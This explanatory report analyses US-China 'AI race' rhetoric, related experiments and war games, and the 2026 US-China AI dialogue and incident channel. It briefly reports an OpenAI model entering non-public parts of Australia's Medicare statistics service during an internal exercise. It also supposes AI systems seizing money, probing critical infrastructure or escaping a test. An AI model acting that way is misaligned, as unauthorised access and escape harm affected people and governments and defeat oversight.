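American companies have invoked China against regulation since at least 2018. That year Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, now Meta, told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Transformer, OpenAI's 2025 submission on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including one on copyright.

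US politicians in both parties describe AI as a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. At the same hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Trump wrote in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

It is harder to show that this talk changed decisions. When California's governor vetoed the safety bill, his stated objection was that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. Officials have also used the race to defend opposite policies. The Biden administration cited it to justify restricting chip sales to China, while Trump's advisers have cited it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible. Some of them probably chose the policy before the argument.

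Chinese official documents have a different tone. The government's AI+ plan, which aims to spread AI through the economy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and China's planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Still, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that Beijing debates policy behind closed doors, so outsiders must infer its aims from public statements and rules. China could publish the same plans even if it were racing in secret.

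The best direct evidence of harm is one remark by a Chinese participant at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was there when the White House published its AI plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance. The participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This fits Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, but it comes from a single unnamed person.

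The research on rhetoric also comes from a fairly small group of people. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper, the article with Loke and the study on which Transformer's report is based. Transformer's editor also co-wrote that study. The study's quotations are easy to check, but its conclusions don't independently support Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier ones. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a separate review of the academic and policy literature by He and Heeks, traces the "cold war" story to securitisation, in which officials justify unusual measures by presenting an issue as a security threat.

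### Surveys, experiments and war games

Most Americans seem to think countries are racing to develop AI, but don't want to drop safety rules to win. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that favours strong competition with China, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. About 85 percent agreed that countries were already competing for the most advanced AI, and 79 percent said it was important for the United States to be ahead. But 80 percent wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules.

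*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in seven countries, including China and the United States. The researchers showed people hypothetical regulations with randomly varied features to measure how much each feature affected their choices. On average, respondents favoured safety over innovation, government authority over private authority, and international rules over national ones. Chinese and American respondents did not share the preference for international rules, so the two publics whose governments would have to agree may be among the harder ones to persuade.

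Neither result shows the effect of the word "race", because that requires an experiment in which only some people see the word. In an older study that came close, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and gave some of them short articles about an AI arms race. People who read about its dangers agreed more with cooperating with China than with spending more on military AI. But everyone in the study, including those who read no article, had first read that analysts believed an arms race was beginning, so the experiment tested the effect of warnings about a race and couldn't isolate the effect of the word itself.

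Laboratory games can test behaviour more directly. In the "idealised AI race" that The Anh Han and colleagues described in 2020, players repeatedly choose between safe development, which is slower and costs more, and unsafe development, which is faster but may end in disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a race of this kind with human participants and found that falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. This supports the idea that players who feel behind will take more risks, and suggests that telling a government it is losing may be more dangerous than telling it that it is in a race.

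War games provide more detailed but less controlled evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 sessions over four years of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. The organisers saw races destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them robust. The organisers did not run matched games with and without race language, and people playing a game about AI rivalry may expect to compete.

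The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence about how a race affects safety than about the effect of calling AI development a race. None of the studies cited here compared the decisions of officials who had heard race rhetoric with those of officials who hadn't. Such a study would be very difficult to run, since few officials in either capital can have avoided the rhetoric.

### The case that the race is real

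Many people who talk about a race think they are describing it, not causing it. China wants to lead in AI, the United States restricts chip sales partly to prevent that, and companies in both countries try to release better models than their rivals. This competition would continue even if officials used another word. Polite language would not protect a government that mistook a determined rival for a cooperative one, and that government could end up with the payoff of 0 in the game.

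Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race partly for safety reasons. In his view, a country with a comfortable lead can slow down for safety work, which is too risky when a rival is close behind. Washington could then also negotiate safety rules from a position of strength.

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this argument some support. When everyone knows who is ahead, doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety level, up to the maximum. But the gain disappears if hostility also doubles. Chip controls may well increase both the lead and hostility to some extent.

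Rendall and colleagues doubt that Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan would work. He assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that the United States could then persuade or force China to accept its terms without unacceptable losses. He also assumes that an American government would choose to spend its lead on safety, though they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in it. Aschenbrenner also has a financial stake in AI, since he later founded an investment fund that mostly buys shares in energy, chip and data centre companies.

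Denying that there is a race may also help whichever side is behind. If both countries slow down, the follower has more time to catch up, and if both share technology, the follower usually learns more. China is short of compute, so it has an interest in rejecting race language, but that does not make its argument wrong. American companies with an interest in race language may also be right that China is a serious competitor.

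The game also shows why a statement like Mao's is hard to trust. A side that means to hold back wants the other side to hold back too, because it then gets 4 instead of 0. But a side that secretly means to race also wants the other side to hold back, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. Both have reason to promise restraint, so the promise doesn't show which kind of government is making it. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. When the economist Gary Charness tested it in a laboratory ten years later, promises often helped, particularly when players sent them before choosing their moves. But his players risked only small sums of money, and a government that fears losing a war will want stronger evidence than a promise.

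## What have the United States and China agreed on AI since June 2026?

Since June 2026 the United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also reported an understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions, but the Chinese account of the same meeting doesn't include it. Neither government has announced any resulting limit on what its companies may train or release.

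### AI talks inside a trade negotiation

After the May summit in Beijing, Bessent said the two countries would discuss a protocol to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors such as criminal groups. He said this would probably happen within four to eight weeks, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of IAPS, an American think tank on AI policy. The first formal talks came about four months after the summit.

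Reuters reported on 4 September that the two governments were preparing to discuss AI safety risks mid-month, with Bessent leading the American side. When a reporter asked Mao Ning about this three days later, she said only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to the Chinese-language site 华侨网.

China and the United States held talks on AI in the United States during their eighth round of trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the talks on 21 September. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), Chinese commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong called them the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The two countries had already held AI talks outside that mechanism, in Geneva in 2024. The spokesman did not say what the negotiators had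 discussed on AI or whether they had settled anything.

Diplomats and security officials led the Geneva talks, while trade negotiators handled the September ones. The trade teams have the advantage of meeting often and having their leaders' backing, and Bessent can speak for Trump more convincingly than a mid-level diplomat could. But a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt talks on AI safety, and Beijing could ask for better access to chips in return for taking part. Karson and Koh say China has sought concessions before in exchange for joining such mechanisms. They think it is less likely to do so if both governments are about equally worried about AI, and they have seen some signs of that since Anthropic's limited release of Mythos.

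### Xi's visit to Washington

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes the AI passages from both accounts. The passages are almost the same, and this table shows the differences.

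| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" throughout the passage |

Only the White House reported an agreement on the name, and the Chinese government has not acted as if it made one. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "AI" throughout, and Chinese officials have kept using the term.

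The two names probably refer to the same thing, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But most researchers use the term for AI far more capable than people. An official who took the American text literally could conclude that an ordinary model's failure was not an "SI incident" and didn't need reporting. The Chinese wording avoids that problem, though "AI incident" could cover anything from a runaway cyberattack to a broken chatbot.

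The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

American officials made clear that they did not want the talks to lead much further. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

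### What an incident channel would need

A warning is most useful when an accident looks like an attack. A 2024 Lawfare article gave the example of an American military drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The United States would want to tell the Chinese military quickly that the drone's actions were unintended. The article also described an AI system that starts gathering money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, which might leave the two governments only minutes to respond.

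The existing lines are too slow for that. Karson and Koh write that the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. China has also left calls unanswered in crises, including after the American bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999 and the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001.

For a new channel to work, a company must first notice that something has gone wrong and tell its own government. Officials must then decide whether the event is serious enough to report, and reach someone in the other capital who understands the technical details and knows what to do next. The table compares Karson and Koh's proposal with what the two governments have made public.

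| Requirement | Karson and Koh's proposal | Public so far |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | A sudden event involving an AI system that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | None |
| Threshold for an alert | Three tiers that govern when and how each side uses the channel | Only Bessent's word "serious" |
| Staff | The State Department with the AI testing centre CAISI; China's foreign ministry with its internet regulator | None |
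| Duty to notify and reply | None, since the channel would be voluntary | Bessent expects swift notice; nothing on replies |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found the same gaps in the public statements on 17 November. The governments may have settled more in private, and they have good reasons to keep details such as telephone numbers and names secret. They have less reason to hide the definition, because AI companies need it to know which events to report to their own governments. Without those reports, the governments will have little information to share through the channel.

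A case from June shows why the definition is hard to write. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. This would probably not count under Karson and Koh's definition, because nobody needed an urgent, large-scale response. But the model had entered a foreign government's system without permission, and a Chinese official might reasonably want to know about a model that could do that. A low threshold would cover such cases but might produce so many alerts that officials stopped reading them carefully.

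It is also hard to decide whether to require a reply. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond to a warning, so one of them could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Requiring an answer within an hour, even just "we have received this and are looking into it", would help. Karson and Koh prefer a voluntary channel because it is easier to agree on and gives neither side an advantage. But the two countries' history of unanswered calls suggests that a voluntary channel may fail when relations are at their worst. Karson and Koh would try to prevent this by having the countries use the channel routinely between emergencies and by giving it to civilian agencies, which they expect political quarrels to disrupt less than military ones.

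The precedents are mixed. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a longer IAPS report by Koh, draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. China cancelled the talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

If the United States warned China that an unreleased model had escaped from a test, it would also reveal roughly how capable the model is. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, but warns that distrust could delay even that. Karson and Koh would exclude hostile acts by either state and reserve the channel for shared problems such as malfunctions, theft by outsiders and loss of control. That seems sensible, but it requires the sender to know what kind of event it is dealing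 with, which it often won't in the first hour.

### Bessent's speech and the November session

By early October, reporters still had no date for the next round. When Bloomberg asked on 8 October when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, Mao referred the question to the "competent department" without naming it, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

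Bessent gave the fullest account of American aims on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. He said they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

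The United States and China have reason to cooperate on AI even as they compete, because both lose if a criminal group gets hold of a dangerous model, whichever of them leads in AI. They can share a method for testing whether a model can be tricked into helping with a weapon without revealing how to build the model. But a good test for a dangerous ability can also show how to bring out that ability, so the exchange will probably have to leave out the most useful tests. China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention testing, so only the American side has described that part of the agenda.

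As of 17 November the two governments had not announced a date for the session, and neither appears to have announced since then that it took place. Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may count the discussion at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen as the November exchange, since Bessent had said that meeting would advance the dialogue. Otherwise, the governments have missed the only deadline they set themselves.

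### Shenzhen and the military understanding

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, three days after Washington announced new limits on renting AI chips to Chinese companies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that both sides might prefer to build trust first on something easier, such as farm trade.

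Chinese and American accounts of the AI discussion differ more than they did in September. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks, and for AI to remain "under human control". It presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two leaders. It mentions "super intelligence" once, in a list of areas where Trump wanted more cooperation.

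Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The headline calls this an agreement, but Trump described a shared opinion, and Xinhua's account doesn't include it. On the same day, Trump told the APEC summit that he opposed any robust regulation of AI.

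The next day, Bessent told the American business channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

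These are three different rules. The first covers every military decision an AI makes, including where to send spare parts. The second would allow an AI to carry out smaller attacks alone. The third applies only to the launch of a major operation, so a commander could approve an offensive and then let drones choose their targets. Bessent was speaking on television and may not have intended these differences, but to follow the understanding, an army would need to know which version its president had accepted.

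The closest precedent is the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) explains that the statement addressed the fear that national leaders might let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war.

The 2024 statement is narrower because it covers only nuclear weapons, but it is firmer in other ways. Both governments published it in nearly the same words, and it refers to human "control", whereas Bessent said that a human must be "involved". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but arguably does not control it.

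The nuclear promise was also fairly easy to make, because neither government is known to have wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war. A strict rule on conventional weapons would be harder to accept. Both armed forces are buying large numbers of drones, and a drone that has lost its radio link is useless unless it can act alone. This may be why the version Bessent described is so loose. Both promises are hard to verify, since an inspector who looks at a missile launcher can't tell whether its software will wait for a person's approval.

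Bessent's account may be accurate even though China hasn't confirmed it. In June, China's disarmament ambassador said that weapons should remain under human control at all times, which goes further than anything Bessent reported. Xi may have repeated the general principle, and Bessent may have reported it as an agreement. Beijing may also prefer to make military commitments at the UN. Until China confirms the understanding, other governments can hold only Washington to it.

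Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the military understanding. In the same interview, he argued that American labs must stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

### Miami

Trump and Xi could meet for a fourth time this year in mid-December, at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies that the United States is chairing. Trump says Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), a Russian report of 5 December.

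The leaders will probably spend most of their time on trade. AsiaOne reports that they still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction and the future of their trade truce, which runs out on 10 January. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami. Even a modest one could be useful, such as a published definition of an incident or a joint sentence on military decisions.

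The wider G20 is unlikely to produce AI rules. Stan reports that the United States has asked it not to govern AI. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported, citing sources, that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and saw the summit as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet.

### What two powers decide for everyone else

That plan for Miami shows a problem with China's position. Mao said in June that AI should not belong to major countries and that rivalry should not dominate it. Talks between Washington and Beijing may reduce rivalry, but if the two governments settle their differences privately, two major countries may have more control over AI.

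On 28 September, a reporter asked whether the new dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China wanted the UN to remain the main channel and was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He called the talks a path towards "AI for good and for all". He did not explain how other countries would learn what the two countries had discussed, or how they could object.

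On 16 November, in answer to a question about the ten-country San Francisco Declaration, Mao repeated that AI is humanity's common wealth and said that nobody should form "closed and exclusive" circles in the field, China News Service reported. Three days later Xi discussed AI with Trump. The US-China dialogue is more exclusive in its membership than the declaration, and no other country can apply to join. But so far it does not aim to restrict who gets sensitive technology, as the declaration does.

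There is a good case for starting with just the United States and China. American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models, so their governments are the ones that can act when a model goes wrong. Karson and Koh point out that a small group has fewer political agendas to reconcile. A meeting of 193 governments also could not deal with an emergency that lasts minutes. Other countries would benefit too if a warning stopped a crisis between the two nuclear powers.

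This arrangement leaves out third countries, as the Medicare case shows. An American model affected an Australian system, but Australia's government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A channel between the United States and China would not have helped Australia. It could even let China learn of a danger to a third country before that country does.

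The protocol Bessent mentioned in May could affect other countries more directly. One effective way to keep powerful models away from criminals is to stop companies from publishing the weights. If the United States and China agreed to do that for models above some level of ability, hospitals and universities in poorer countries would lose access to the best free models. Mao has cited such models as China's contribution to those countries. The limit might well be justified, but the countries that rely most on open models would have had no say in it.

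The treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading is a partial comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of it in 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons objected that the drafts bound them much more tightly than the two superpowers, and they won a promise of disarmament negotiations in the final text. India still refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory. The countries without nuclear weapons had some bargaining power because the treaty needed their signatures, whereas a deal between the American and Chinese governments about their own AI companies would not need other countries to sign.

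Other countries can speak at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met on 6 July. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that "every government has a seat at the table" there, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. But the United States rejects any move towards global governance, so China has to accept two-power talks if it wants a serious discussion of rules with Washington.

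China could do more to reconcile the two aims. It could publish its own account of each session with the United States, report to the UN dialogue afterward, or propose that either government also warn any third country in danger. Karson and Koh would leave room for more countries to join the channel later. None of these steps would require the United States to agree to a global regulator. It would have to accept some of them, but China could publish its account alone.
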